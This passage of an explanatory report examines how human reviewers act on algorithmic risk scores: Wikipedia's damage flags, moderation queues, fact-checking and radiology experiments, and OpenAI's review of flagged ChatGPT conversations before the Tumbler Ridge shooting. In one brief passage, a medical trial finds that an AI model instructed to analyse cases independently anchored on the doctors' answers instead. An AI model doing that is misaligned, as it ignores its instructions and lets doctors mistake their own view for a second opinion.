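| 0.60 to 0.95 | 12,000 | 4,100 | Moderators review them |
| Below 0.60 | 985,000 | 3,000 | They stay up |

Even if the moderators made no mistakes, 3,000 violations would stay up each day and 100 harmless posts would come down. If the moderators wrongly cleared a tenth of the violations they reviewed, another 410 would stay up. A platform that studied only its moderators' decisions would never discover the 3,000. It would also have to pay people to check a random sample of low-scoring posts, and 10,000 of those would contain only about 30 violations.

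Sometimes software acts on a score without a moderator. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports a trial on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, in which software hid posts and comments from the feed if they scored 0.70 or more. The software scored only content from members who had set their language to English, so it couldn't hide what other members wrote.

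A score can also determine what readers see before a moderator reviews a case. In the comment sections of AOL, an American news portal, software publishes some comments at once and sends them to a moderator to check, but holds others until a moderator approves them. A moderator can overrule the software by approving a held comment, but if that happens a day later, most of the comment's potential readers may have gone.

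When the software flags more posts than moderators can read, the order of the queue matters as much as the threshold. A platform could sort by score alone, but a better order would also reflect how bad the violation would be and how many people would see it:

priority = probability of a violation × severity × expected views

Suppose a post that is probably a mild insult has a score of 0.9, a severity of 1 and 500 expected views. Multiplied together, these give it a priority of 450. A possible death threat with a score of 0.3, a severity of 20 and 2,000 expected views has a priority of 12,000. Sorting by score would put the insult first. The formula needs a calibrated score, and somebody has to decide that a threat is 20 times as bad as an insult. Moderators who know how the queue works can also roughly guess a post's score from its position, even if the screen doesn't show it.

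### Coloured flags on Wikipedia

Wikipedia offers unusually good evidence on the effects of flagging, because researchers can see both the scores and how people responded to them. Volunteers there check recent edits and revert (undo) the bad ones. *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2021) covers this work on 23 language editions between January 2019 and March 2020.

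A system called ORES gave each Wikipedia edit a score from 0 to 1 for the probability that it was damaging. The system was trained partly on edits that volunteers had labelled without seeing who made them. An optional add-on, RCFilters, turned the score into a coloured mark in the list of recent changes: yellow for "maybe damaging", orange for "likely damaging" and red for "very likely damaging". The list showed the colour but not the score. It also showed whether the editor had an account, and whether a registered editor had created a user page, Wikipedia's version of a profile.

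As in the study of bail judges, the researchers compared cases just below and just above each threshold. They took edits that scored within 0.03 of the threshold, adjusted for the small difference in score, and counted how many of the edits someone else reverted within 48 hours. The table gives their estimates for English Wikipedia.

| Editor | Reverted just below yellow | Just above yellow | Just below orange | Just above orange |
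|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone | 6% | 17% | 25% | 47% |
| Unregistered | 13.5% | 19.2% | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| Registered | 4.6% | 14.3% | 15.5% | 44.5% |

A yellow mark roughly tripled the chance that an edit was reverted, even though the default settings hid yellow marks. At the red threshold, the reversion rate rose less, from about 73 to 80 percent. That result is less reliable because bots on some editions automatically revert edits that reach the red threshold.

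These jumps are much larger than any the child-protection scores produced, but they don't show that volunteers deferred to the software. Edits on either side of the orange line are about equally damaging, yet volunteers reverted 22 more in every 100 on the upper side. They were missing damaging edits below the line, removing harmless ones above it, or probably both. A mark makes an edit easier to find and also makes it look worse, and the study can't separate those two effects. Separating them would require knowing which edits volunteers opened and left alone.

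Some evidence suggests that the extra reversions weren't careless. TeBlunthuis and colleagues counted how often a third person undid a reversion, a sign that the original edit was fine. For edits by unregistered editors, the share of reversions that were undone fell slightly at the orange threshold, from 3.1 to 2.8 percent. The test is weak because few people check other people's reversions, and those who do may see the same orange mark.

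The flags also changed whose edits volunteers reverted. Just below the orange line, unregistered editors were 18 percentage points more likely than registered ones to have an edit reverted, and just above it the gap was 6 points. The gap narrowed even though ORES overestimated the risk from unregistered editors. On his research group's blog, TeBlunthuis explains that volunteers were already watching unregistered editors closely, so the flags helped most with damage by editors the volunteers tended to trust.

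That is a gain in fairness, but the flags narrowed the gap by raising the reversion rate for both groups, with a larger increase for registered editors. Unregistered editors made 87 percent of the edits near the orange threshold, so by these figures about four in five of the extra reversions were still of their edits.

Among registered editors, the yellow flag had the opposite effect on newcomers. The reversion rate rose from 5.6 to 18.1 percent for editors without a user page, but only from 4.0 to 7.4 percent for those with one. TeBlunthuis and colleagues suggest that volunteers may not have been treating people without user pages unfairly to begin with, or that bias in the model may have outweighed the flag's benefit. Wang and Zhu replicated much of the study in *How are ML-Based Online Content Moderation Systems Actually Used?* (2022) and found that differences between Wikipedia communities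 may matter too. Halfaker helped build ORES, and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, helped fund the original study.

TeBlunthuis and colleagues question whether thresholds are a fair way to direct attention, since an edit just above a threshold gets much more scrutiny than a nearly identical one just below it. They prefer the approach of Huggle, a tool that ranks edits by how likely they are to be vandalism and encourages volunteers to start at the top. Volunteers would still stop somewhere, but the cutoff would depend on how much time they had.

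### Wikipedia's newer score

Wikimedia's developers have since built a second model, called revert risk. It works across languages, so it can serve editions that never had ORES models. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add revertrisk-language-agnostic to RecentChanges filters*, a page on the developers' task tracker, describes a plan to add the model alongside the older filters, with a single flag at 0.95 instead of several colours. In later work recorded on Phabricator, developers set the threshold to keep false positives below 15 percent. The older system was still in use in February 2026, when the ORES infrastructure failed and the filters for recent changes stopped working, according to an incident record on Phabricator.

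ORES estimates whether an edit is damaging, while the new revert risk score estimates whether someone will revert it. Like Allegheny County's score, which predicts removal from home, the revert risk score partly predicts what reviewers will do. If developers train future versions on reversions that happened because of a flag, they will treat some of the score's own influence as evidence of damage.

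Developers have also proposed on Wikimedia Phabricator that Wikipedia's abuse filter act on a high revert-risk score before an edit is saved. Depending on the action, the filter could then block an edit before any volunteer could disagree with the score.

### The job of a moderator

Most large platforms rely on paid moderators rather than volunteers. *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a workforce made up largely of contractors, and cites research linking the work to burnout, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder. Automation hasn't removed the need for human moderators. People were involved in 99.75 percent of X's more than two million removals of hate speech, according to the platform's 2024 transparency report, which the paper cites.

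A classifier can make moderators' work more efficient but also worse for them, because more of the posts they see break the rules. On the invented platform, 1 percent of all posts break the rules, compared with 34 percent of the posts that moderators review. Sorting the queue by severity would put the worst of these posts together at the start of a shift.

Park and colleagues tested whether altering comments could protect moderators. They asked 80 people to moderate 100 comments for a fictional news site. For some participants, the software hid which group a comment attacked or softened the offensive words. Accuracy was between 75 and 80 percent in every condition. Participants who saw altered comments were no less tired or upset afterwards, although many said in interviews that the system had helped. They also rated the comments as less hateful, which could lead to lighter penalties on a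 platform where the penalty depends on severity. A single session may be too short to show a benefit, since real moderators' distress builds up over months.

Time pressure affects whether moderators can use anything beyond the score. *BIASX* (Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which paid online workers took a median of 10.6 seconds to judge a post on its own and about 15 seconds when they also had an explanation of what it implied. At those speeds, a worker would judge about 340 posts an hour without explanations and 240 with them. Professional moderators may work at a different pace, but if a quota leaves them ten seconds a post, they will have to skip the explanation or fall behind.

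Audits can also encourage moderators to follow the score. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reports that volunteer moderators on Reddit disagreed on 13 percent of comments in one study and 23 percent in another. An employer who counts every disagreement with a second reviewer as an error will therefore mark down many reasonable decisions. If the second reviewer also sees the score, a moderator can protect her accuracy rating by agreeing with the score, much as Kentucky's judges could protect themselves from blame by following a recommendation.

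Koshy and colleagues' system, Venire, uses a model to find these disputed cases instead of harmful ones. It predicts how each moderator on a team would decide and sends cases where they are likely to disagree to several of them. On a public set of comments, sending a third of cases to a panel made decisions almost as consistent as sending all of them. On a smaller set based on a real Reddit rule, similar consistency required sending 60 percent of cases to a panel, which few volunteer teams could manage.

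### Explanations, rules and arguments

Aids for moderators are meant to give them more information than a number. Zhang and colleagues tested written explanations on 454 online workers, who each judged 30 posts. Ten posts were easy. The researchers picked the other 20 from posts that a toxicity classifier had got wrong, since these are the cases where a platform most needs a person to correct the score. Half of the 20 were subtly hateful, and half looked hateful but were harmless.

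Explanations written by experts raised accuracy on the subtly hateful posts by 7.2 percentage points. Explanations from GPT-3.5, an older language model, raised it by 2.4 points and were right for six of the ten posts. When the model explained one hateful post as harmless, 39.8 percent of people who saw the explanation gave the right answer, compared with 55.4 percent of those who saw no explanation. Newer models would make fewer mistakes like this, but moderators who rarely see a wrong explanation may become less likely to question one.

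In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) asked people to decide in advance when to trust a model, rather than check its answers one at a time. In their experiment, 240 online workers searched a collection of comments, looked at how the model had judged them and chose keywords. The model could then report only comments that contained one of those keywords and that it rated toxic. "You" turned out to be a useful keyword because the model was good at telling a personal attack from an ordinary use of the word, though reporting every comment that contained "you" would have made a very poor filter.

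These rules increased the share of the model's reported comments that were toxic. They also beat simple keyword filters on Wikipedia comments like those the model had learned from, but not on Reddit comments, where the model was much weaker. Some participants also saw a list of the words the model relied on most. The list helped them write rules faster but led some to choose words that people on Reddit often use harmlessly.

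The model also raised false alarms outside the experiment. When Lai and colleagues let a version of it report comments on a real Reddit forum, the moderators asked for it to be shut down because of them. Delegation rules might have helped, but comments outside the rules aren't reported, so a team that wrote narrow rules would again miss the violations they don't cover.

Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, tested AI help for users who report illegal posts, a right they have under the EU's Digital Services Act. The 450 participants, who lived in Germany and were not moderators, had to match illegal posts to the correct provision of German law. One group had no help, a second saw one suggested provision with a reason, and a third saw arguments for and against several provisions. In both groups with help, the AI was right about one post and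 wrong about another.

| | Single suggestion | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Correct choices when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The arguments prevented many errors even though, when the AI was wrong, they favoured the wrong provision. By these figures, they would produce more correct choices overall if the AI was wrong more than about 14 percent of the time:

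4.7 ÷ (4.7 + 28.0) = 0.14

The 4.7-point advantage of the single suggestion could be due to chance, so the true break-even point may be lower. But the arguments didn't improve the reasons people wrote in their reports or make people less likely to demand severe action when the AI suggested an overly broad provision. The task also takes nearly four minutes, which makes it very different from working through a moderator's queue.

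### Do professional moderators follow the score?

Researchers have published very little on this question. *Power Echoes* (2026) describes moderators as over-relying on algorithmic suggestions, but cites only one earlier study as support. Most of the experiments above used online workers or ordinary users. Wikipedia's volunteers choose which edits to check, and no employer monitors their error rate.

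Barnoy's study of AOL comments comes closest, because it includes the decisions of paid moderators on real comments. The moderators agreed with the software on six of ten comments. Of the other four, they blocked three that the software had published and approved one that it had held. So these moderators didn't always accept the software's decisions. But the company that runs the comment system supplied the data, and the ten comments were chosen as typical examples of different violations, so we can't reliably estimate from them how often moderators override the software. Barnoy also had no record of what the moderators would have decided without the software.

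Official transparency rules haven't filled the gap. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to disclose how they use automated tools and human oversight. Bluesky, a social network, says that people and AI moderate its content together, yet *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) had to estimate the human share from how long labels took to appear. Very fast labels probably come from software alone. A slow label may mean that a person considered the post carefully, or that the post waited in a queue for hours before someone accepted the score in two seconds. X's figure of 99.75 percent has the same weakness, since it includes removals that involved a person whether or not that person's judgement made a difference.

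Platforms could use their own records to separate a label's effect on moderators' judgement from its effect on their attention. If they log each post's score, what the moderator's screen showed, the decision, the time it took and the result of any appeal, they can repeat the Wikipedia comparison using only posts that a moderator opened. A jump in removals at the score where the displayed label changes would then show that the label influenced judgement. When a platform replaces its classifier, it can also run the old and new models on the same posts and check whether moderators' decisions shifted with the scores.

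The clearest way to test whether seeing the score improves moderators' decisions would be to hide the score on a random share of posts in the review queue, as researchers did with families in the child-protection trials. A panel that doesn't know the scores could then judge a sample from both groups.

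## Choosing what reviewers see, when they see it and which cases they get

A platform that lets software remove the highest-scoring posts and sends moderators only the uncertain ones assumes that moderators would add little to the clear cases. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) compared this division of work with several others in a fact-checking experiment. This division worked best, and once software had taken the clear cases, showing people scores for the rest made almost no difference. Some of these lessons change in safety work, mainly because missing a danger usually does far more harm than raising a false alarm.

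### Comparing reviewers with the score

Suppose a calibrated score x is the probability that a post breaks the rules. A moderator who always follows the score removes the post if x is above 0.5 and otherwise leaves it up, so her accuracy is the larger of x and 1 − x:

accuracy of following the score = max{x, 1 − x}

V(x) is the chance that a reviewer who sees the score x decides correctly. If reviewers who see a score of 0.9 are right 82 percent of the time, V(0.9) is 0.82, which is 8 percentage points worse than following the score. Following a score of 0.5 gives the correct decision half the time, so reviewers who are right 62 percent of the time at that score do 12 points better.

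These losses and gains can cancel out. If 60 percent of posts score 0.9 and the other 40 percent score 0.5, the results are:

- reviewers decide everything: 0.6 × 0.82 + 0.4 × 0.62 = 74.0 percent
- software decides everything: 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 74.0 percent
- software decides the 0.9s and reviewers the 0.5s: 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.62 = 78.8 percent

A manager who compared only the first two results would wrongly conclude that reviewers add nothing.

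Agarwal and colleagues measured V(x) by asking 1,501 Americans to each judge whether 30 statements written from Wikipedia pages were true. About 65 percent were. Participants saw GPT-4o's calibrated probability that each statement was true, could search the web, and earned 35 cents for each correct answer. They were right 73.5 percent of the time, almost the same as the 73.3 percent they would have got by following the score. Their accuracy at three scores shows where they helped.

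| Probability that the statement is true | Accuracy of following the score | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People did worse than the score when it was below 33 percent or above 69 percent, and better in between. Part of their advantage on uncertain statements probably came from searching the web, which GPT-4o couldn't do.

The researchers then tested five arrangements on 2,000 new participants.

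| Who decided, and what people saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decided everything, with no score | 68.9% |
| People decided everything, with the exact score | 72.3% |
| People decided everything, with one of three scores | 72.5% |
| Software decided the clear cases, and people the rest with no score | 74.7% |
| Software decided the clear cases, and people the rest with the exact score | 74.9% |

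Showing people the scores raised their accuracy by about 3.5 points when they had to decide every case. When software had already handled the clear cases, the scores added only 0.2 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The scores on the remaining cases were all fairly close to 50 percent, so they gave people little information.

People who saw no scores were still told what share of the statements they would judge were true. That share was 65 percent when they judged every statement and 57 percent when software handled the clear cases. A service that automates part of its queue should tell reviewers the new base rate, or they will judge the remaining cases by their experience of the earlier mix.

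When the software is more accurate, human review may add little accuracy or even reduce it. In the August 2026 version of the paper, the researchers estimated the results for GPT-5.6 Sol with web search. Sol alone was right 86.4 percent of the time. Giving people the most uncertain 14 percent of statements would raise that to only 86.7 percent, and having people judge every statement with Sol's scores would lower it to 83.0 percent. These estimates assume that people would respond to Sol's scores as they did to GPT-4o's.

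### Exact numbers or bands

For the three-score arrangement, the researchers divided GPT-4o's scores into three bands and showed people only the band's average, which was 24, 57 or 81 percent. This worked about as well as the exact score because participants' accuracy changed fairly steadily within each band. Merging the bands would have reduced accuracy much more. For example, if half the statements scored 24 percent and half scored 81 percent, people who saw those scores would be right about 76 percent of the time, compared with about 63 percent if they saw only the average of 52.5 percent.

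Participants always saw a percentage, so this result supports showing coarse numbers but not necessarily coloured flags or labels such as "high risk". On Wikipedia, volunteers reverted far more of the edits that scored just above a colour threshold than of those just below it.

A simple recommendation can work better than an exact score when reviewers know nothing that the software doesn't. Agarwal and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Dreyfuss and Hoong in which people did better when shown one of two possible signals than when shown the exact score. A vague signal gives people less reason to depart from the software's advice, which helps only if they usually make things worse by departing from it.

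Even if people give confident scores too little weight, exaggerating those scores could eventually lower accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the effect of showing 100 percent whenever the true figure is 75 percent or more. Accuracy would appear to rise from 73.5 to 74.7 percent, but it would fall to 73.3 percent once people learned what the exaggerated scores meant, because they would have lost the information that the exaggeration hid.

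### Why people gave confident scores too little weight

The fact-checkers' main problem was overconfidence in their own judgement. They were wrong about 29 percent of the statements they called definitely false and 16 percent of those they called definitely true. The researchers estimated that correcting the fact-checkers' overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their distrust of the AI would raise it by only 0.1. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, and it assumes everyone combines evidence in the same way.

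In an earlier study, first published in 2023, Agarwal, Moehring and two other researchers had reached a different conclusion. They gave 227 radiologists an AI's probabilities for diseases on chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists, yet its probabilities did not improve their diagnoses on average. Diagnoses got better when the AI gave a disease a very low probability and worse when it gave an intermediate one. The radiologists put roughly the right weight on their own evidence and far too little on the AI's probabilities.

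The researchers estimated these weights in log-odds, so someone who combines independent evidence correctly gives each source a weight of 1. Suppose a disease has a base rate of 50 percent, the reviewer estimates 30 percent and the AI estimates 80 percent.

| Reviewer | Weight on own evidence | Weight on AI's evidence | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1 | 1 | 63% |
| Radiologist | 0.88 | 0.26 | 40% |
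| Fact-checker | 1.6 | 0.8 | 44% |

The radiologist and the fact-checker both end up on the wrong side of 50 percent, but they need different help. The fact-checker has to learn how often she is wrong when she feels sure. The radiologist needs a reason to trust the AI more, but trust alone could backfire, because the radiologists in the study also counted evidence twice when their judgment and the AI's were based on the same thing on the X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to advice, though two studies with different tasks can't establish this.

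Confident scores also made people work less. Fact-checkers spent about 40 percent less time on a statement when the score was 100 percent than when it was 50 percent. Spending less time did little harm to the quality of their own evidence, except on statements the AI rated as probably false. The drop in effort is more worrying in safety work, where a reviewer may be the only person who could notice that a confident score is wrong.

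Pranav Rajpurkar, who co-wrote the radiology study, and the physician Eric Topol have since argued for giving AI and radiologists clearly separate roles, according to a press release from RSNA (2025). Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* describes one version, in which AI handles some scans alone, radiologists handle others, and they share the rest. The radiology study supports separate roles, but only through a calculation of the best arrangement, which nobody in the study worked under. Even if missing a disease were extremely harmful, that arrangement would involve radiologists in about half of cases, and in most of those they would work without the AI's probabilities.

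### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

V(x) counts every mistake equally, which is reasonable for trivia from Wikipedia but not for cases involving suicide or child abuse. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the method can handle other aims, so a safety service could measure the average harm from reviewers' decisions at each score instead of the reviewers' accuracy.

The probability of danger at which reviewers should act depends on how the loss from a false alarm compares with the loss from a miss. If acting on a dangerous case prevents the harm, this threshold is the loss from a false alarm divided by the sum of the two losses.

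| How many false alarms are as bad as one miss | Act when the risk is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 20 | 4.8% |
| 100 | 1.0% |

The second row matches the typical trade-off that Agarwal and colleagues inferred from radiologists' recommendations. In the third row, a reviewer should act on a case with a 10 percent risk even though it is probably harmless. Clearing 100 such cases would cause ten misses, which are as bad as 200 false alarms. Acting on all 100 would cause 90 false alarms.

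Counting a miss as worse than a false alarm can also reverse the conclusion about whether reviewers help. Suppose 1,000 cases each have a calibrated score of 2 percent, 20 of them are dangerous, and a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms. Reviewers catch 12 of the dangerous cases and wrongly act on 98 of the 980 harmless ones.

| | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy | Total cost, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
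| Follow the score and clear every case | 20 | 0 | 98.0% | 400 |
| Let reviewers decide | 8 | 98 | 89.4% | 258 |

The reviewers are almost 9 points less accurate than the score, but their errors cost less overall. They save the equivalent of 142 false alarms over 1,000 reviews, so their work is worthwhile if each review costs less than about a seventh as much as a false alarm. A service that judged them only by accuracy would automate these cases.

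A service that screens for rare harms can also automate less. The fact-checking software could report high confidence that a statement was true or that it was false, but a calibrated score for a rare harm is seldom near 100 percent. Even the flagged patients in the neurology trial had an average predicted risk of about 3 percent. Such a service could safely automate dismissals at most, and people would still need to check a random sample of them. It would also need different boundaries for its bands. The experiment's boundaries of 40 and 68 percent would put a case with a 1 percent risk in the same band as one with a 30 percent risk.

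All of this assumes that the scores are calibrated. The fact-checking researchers knew whether each of nearly 42,000 statements was true, so they could group the AI's raw scores and replace each one with the share of true statements in its group. A clinic would struggle to do the same for rare harms. Among 500 patients with a true risk of 1 percent, it would expect five cases of harm, give or take about four, so it could barely tell a risk of 0.5 percent from one of 1.5 percent. If cases scored at 90 percent turn out positive only 60 percent of the time, automating them would get four in ten decisions wrong, and reviewers would be right to discount the score.

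Professional reviewers also differ more from one another than a single V(x) suggests. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers saw false alarms from an AI on brain scans. The share of these scans rated as unremarkable fell from 63 to 23 percent among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63 percent among very experienced ones. The study used only 20 scans, so these figures are rough, but they suggest measuring V(x) separately for new and senior staff. Among the fact-checkers, tailoring the arrangement to people's ability would have added at most about half a point.

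A service can also choose a threshold to suit its staff. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* (2026) found that retina specialists rarely raised false alarms but varied in how much disease they caught. It suggests pairing readers who seldom flag anything with more sensitive software, though it didn't test this.

### Asking for a judgement before showing the score

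A reviewer who records her own judgement before seeing the score can't copy it, and an auditor can later see whether the score changed her mind. But she may then defend her first answer. In Douglas County, child-protection teams opened the score only after reaching an initial decision, and they usually explained away any disagreement with it.

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 70 doctors to test whether it matters if they consult AI before or after giving their own answer. Some used a customised version of GPT-4 from the start of each written case. The others answered first, then pasted their answers into the system, which was meant to make its own assessment and compare it with theirs.

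Doctors who saw the AI's output first scored 85 percent. Those who answered first scored 82 percent after seeing it, up from 75 percent before. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance. On final diagnoses and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient most, doctors who saw the output first scored 8.9 points higher (95 percent confidence interval 1.1 to 16). The AI scored 87 percent by itself, so seeing its output early was likely to help. With a poor AI, the result might be reversed.

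Answering first took a little longer. The difference was not significant across all doctors, but after the researchers excluded six who hadn't followed the instructions, it was 92 seconds a case, or about 15 percent. In a long queue, that could leave less time for difficult cases.

In the same trial, Everett and colleagues instructed the AI to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers, but the transcripts suggested that it was anchoring on those answers anyway. A doctor could then mistake her own view, repeated by the AI, for a second opinion. To prevent this, a service should produce and store the score before the reviewer enters anything. That isn't possible with a tool like Spain's VioGén, which calculates the risk from an officer's answers.

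The argument for asking reviewers to judge a case before they see its score is therefore stronger when the aim is to audit reviewers, which takes only a sample of cases, than when it is to improve their decisions.

### Giving reasons and showing uncertainty

A reason helps most when it leads the reviewer to something she can check. If the nurse in the earlier example had seen "recent overdose" beside the 40 percent score, she would have known which record to question.

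*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, 53 of which dealt with explanations or displays of uncertainty. In 38 of the 53, these features made the AI's output easier to interpret and diagnoses more accurate. In 22, some formats gave clinicians more to process or led them to rely on the AI too much. Some studies found both benefits and harms, and the counts don't show how large either were.

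Giving reviewers more text doesn't reliably help them. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) tested several formats of advice on doctors reading radiology cases. Compared with no advice, a language model's standard answer raised accuracy by 5.0 points (95 percent confidence interval −1.8 to 11.8), and a ranked list of possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0). These intervals are wide enough that either format could have a useful effect or none.

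Reasons can also make wrong advice more persuasive. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, tested software that underlined sentences in a child's records that matched the official criteria for autism, then suggested whether the child had it. When the suggestion was wrong, trainees were never right, while fully trained clinicians were right 67 percent of the time. Clinicians felt confident whether or not the software was right. The percentages imply that only about ten decisions involved a wrong suggestion, so the exact figures are unreliable. But underlined sentences draw attention to the evidence the software used, and an inexperienced reader may not look for what it missed.

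The same software had a slider that made its criteria stricter or more lenient, which could change the suggested diagnosis. A clinician could use the slider to see how easily the suggestion changed, but she could also move it until the suggestion matched her own diagnosis. A service that offers such a control should log how reviewers use it.

Displays of uncertainty are meant to help reviewers decide when to rely on their own judgement, but they may not work. In the radiology study, radiologists saw exact probabilities and still did worse when those probabilities were uncertain. Uncertain scores neither helped nor harmed the fact-checkers much. A service could find out whether middling scores help its own reviewers by hiding those scores in a random half of cases.

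Reviewers also need a way to act on their own uncertainty. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment in which access to AI advice reduced how often people withheld judgement by about 16 points and their accuracy by about 18 points. Raising the stakes didn't significantly change either effect. A reviewer who stops noticing that she doesn't know won't ask a colleague for help, so a "refer to a second reviewer" button may do little unless managers check how often people use it. Each referral also takes a second reviewer's time. That reviewer should not see the score or the first reviewer's view until she has formed her own.

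### Requiring a written reason to override

A manager can check a written reason, such as "The overdose belongs to another patient", and may find an error that affects other cases. Writing a reason may also make a reviewer reconsider before she dismisses a correct score on a hunch.

But the extra work discourages good overrides as well as bad ones, as it did in the annotation experiment by Beck and colleagues. The effect could be worse for rare harms, where dismissing the flag is usually right. If 5 of 100 flags are true, a reviewer who makes no mistakes would have to justify 95 dismissals. At a minute each, that is more than an hour and a half of typing, which she could avoid by acting on flags she believes are false.

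Reviewers under that pressure will probably paste in stock phrases, much as Kentucky's judges could override a recommendation with the words "flight risk". A better rule would require a reason in a random sample of cases, whether or not the reviewer followed the score. Reviewers would then have the same amount of writing to do whichever way they decided, and managers would also see why reviewers accepted wrong scores. For the few decisions that could cause severe harm, such as removing a child from home, a reason is worth requiring every time.

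### Telling reviewers what happened

The fact-checking experiment offers little evidence that feedback quickly reduces overconfidence. Participants saw the right answer after every statement, but over 30 or 40 statements their accuracy hardly changed, although they got faster. Everyone received this feedback, so the experiment can't show whether they would have been even more overconfident without it.

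Safety reviewers usually get much worse feedback. If a reviewer handles 20 flags a week and is told the outcomes, she will see about one true case a week at a PPV of 5 percent, and about one every four months at a PPV of 0.3 percent. Feedback on individual cases could therefore lead her to dismiss every flag. A single tragedy could then lead her to take too many flags seriously.

Pooling the team's results helps with the small numbers. Every few months, a manager could tell the whole team how often harm followed the flags they dismissed and the flags they acted on, broken down by score. The figures for flags they acted on can mislead, because when help prevents harm, a correct warning looks like a false alarm. Test cases with known answers avoid that problem and can include as many dangerous examples as the team needs for practice. If danger is far more common in the practice files than in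 the real queue, the manager should tell reviewers the true base rate, or they will overestimate the risk in real cases.

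## Reviewing chatbot conversations flagged as dangerous

Reviewers at OpenAI read ChatGPT conversations that software has flagged and help decide whether to tell the police or someone close to the user. They work from what the user typed and do not interview the user or call a family doctor. In June 2025 they reviewed an account that the software had flagged over gun violence. OpenAI banned the user but did not call the police, and eight months later the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The lawsuits that followed are mainly about how people at OpenAI handled the flag.

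### From a flag to a ban, a message or a call to the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles possible violence. Classifiers, reasoning models and other automated tools scan what users write and do. Trained staff read each flagged conversation in context, along with any pattern in the user's behaviour, and can dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case. Staff investigate escalated cases at greater length, assess the risk against structured criteria and consult mental health and behavioural experts about difficult ones. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The document doesn't detail the criteria. It also doesn't specify whether reviewers see a numeric score, a category or only the conversation, so it is unclear how far the research on anchoring applies to them.

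When the danger is self-harm, the message may go to a friend or relative instead. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that an adult user can nominate another adult, who has a week to accept. If the software detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team then reviews the case and aims to finish in under an hour. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact gets a short message explaining that self-harm came up and encouraging them to check in, without a transcript.

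The user therefore gets a warning before any person has looked at the case. Reviewers can stop a mistaken message to the contact, but they can't take back the warning. It might prompt a user to call a friend or to stop confiding in anyone. Speed matters in a suicidal crisis, but reviewers could also meet the one-hour goal by skimming cases. OpenAI gives no figures for how often it meets that goal or how long reviewers spend on each case.

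Clinical suicide models produce mostly false alarms even when they use medical records, and OpenAI's reviewers will probably make some mistakes too. But a mistaken message to a friend the user chose does fairly little harm. If a mistaken message does a twentieth as much harm as a warranted one does good, reviewers should send it whenever the risk is above about 5 percent, while the threshold for a police visit should be much higher.

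Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's can also get a notice if software and reviewers detect signs of acute distress. Since July 2026, OpenAI has also alerted them when it deactivates the teenager's account over violence, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). These alerts are riskier than a message to a trusted contact, because a teenager may be in distress about something a parent did.

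Constantin also describes a plan for ChatGPT to end conversations automatically when a user seems fixated on violence. OpenAI may pause an account after this happens several times. Wrongly ending a chat does little harm, but any chat that ends early leaves reviewers with less to read if they later have to judge the user.

### What OpenAI knew about the Tumbler Ridge user

O'Leary (2026), a vice president at OpenAI, confirmed in a letter to Canada's AI minister that an automated system detected the account in June 2025. Staff then considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but saw no "credible and imminent planning" that met the threshold for a referral.

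The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026), citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reports that the user had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days and that about a dozen staff debated what to do. Some saw a sign of real violence and urged leaders to alert the Canadian police, but the leaders decided against it.

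On 10 February 2026 the user, who was 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and a member of staff at the local secondary school, and then herself. After her name became public, OpenAI found that she had opened a second ChatGPT account. The company's software had caught her first account, but its system for detecting banned users who return had missed the second.

Families of seven victims sued OpenAI in April. Thirty more people who were at the school sued on 2 September (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*), and British Columbia sued on 21 September. The plaintiffs allege much more than OpenAI has confirmed.

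| Claim | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| Software flagged the account, staff reviewed it, and OpenAI banned it without telling the police | OpenAI confirms it |
| Some staff urged leaders to alert the police | The Wall Street Journal reports it from unnamed sources |
| The investigations team found a credible threat and recommended a referral, which leaders refused | The plaintiffs allege it |
| The team responsible for public relations overruled the investigators | The September plaintiffs allege it, and OpenAI denies it |
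| A call to the police could have prevented the shooting | British Columbia alleges it |

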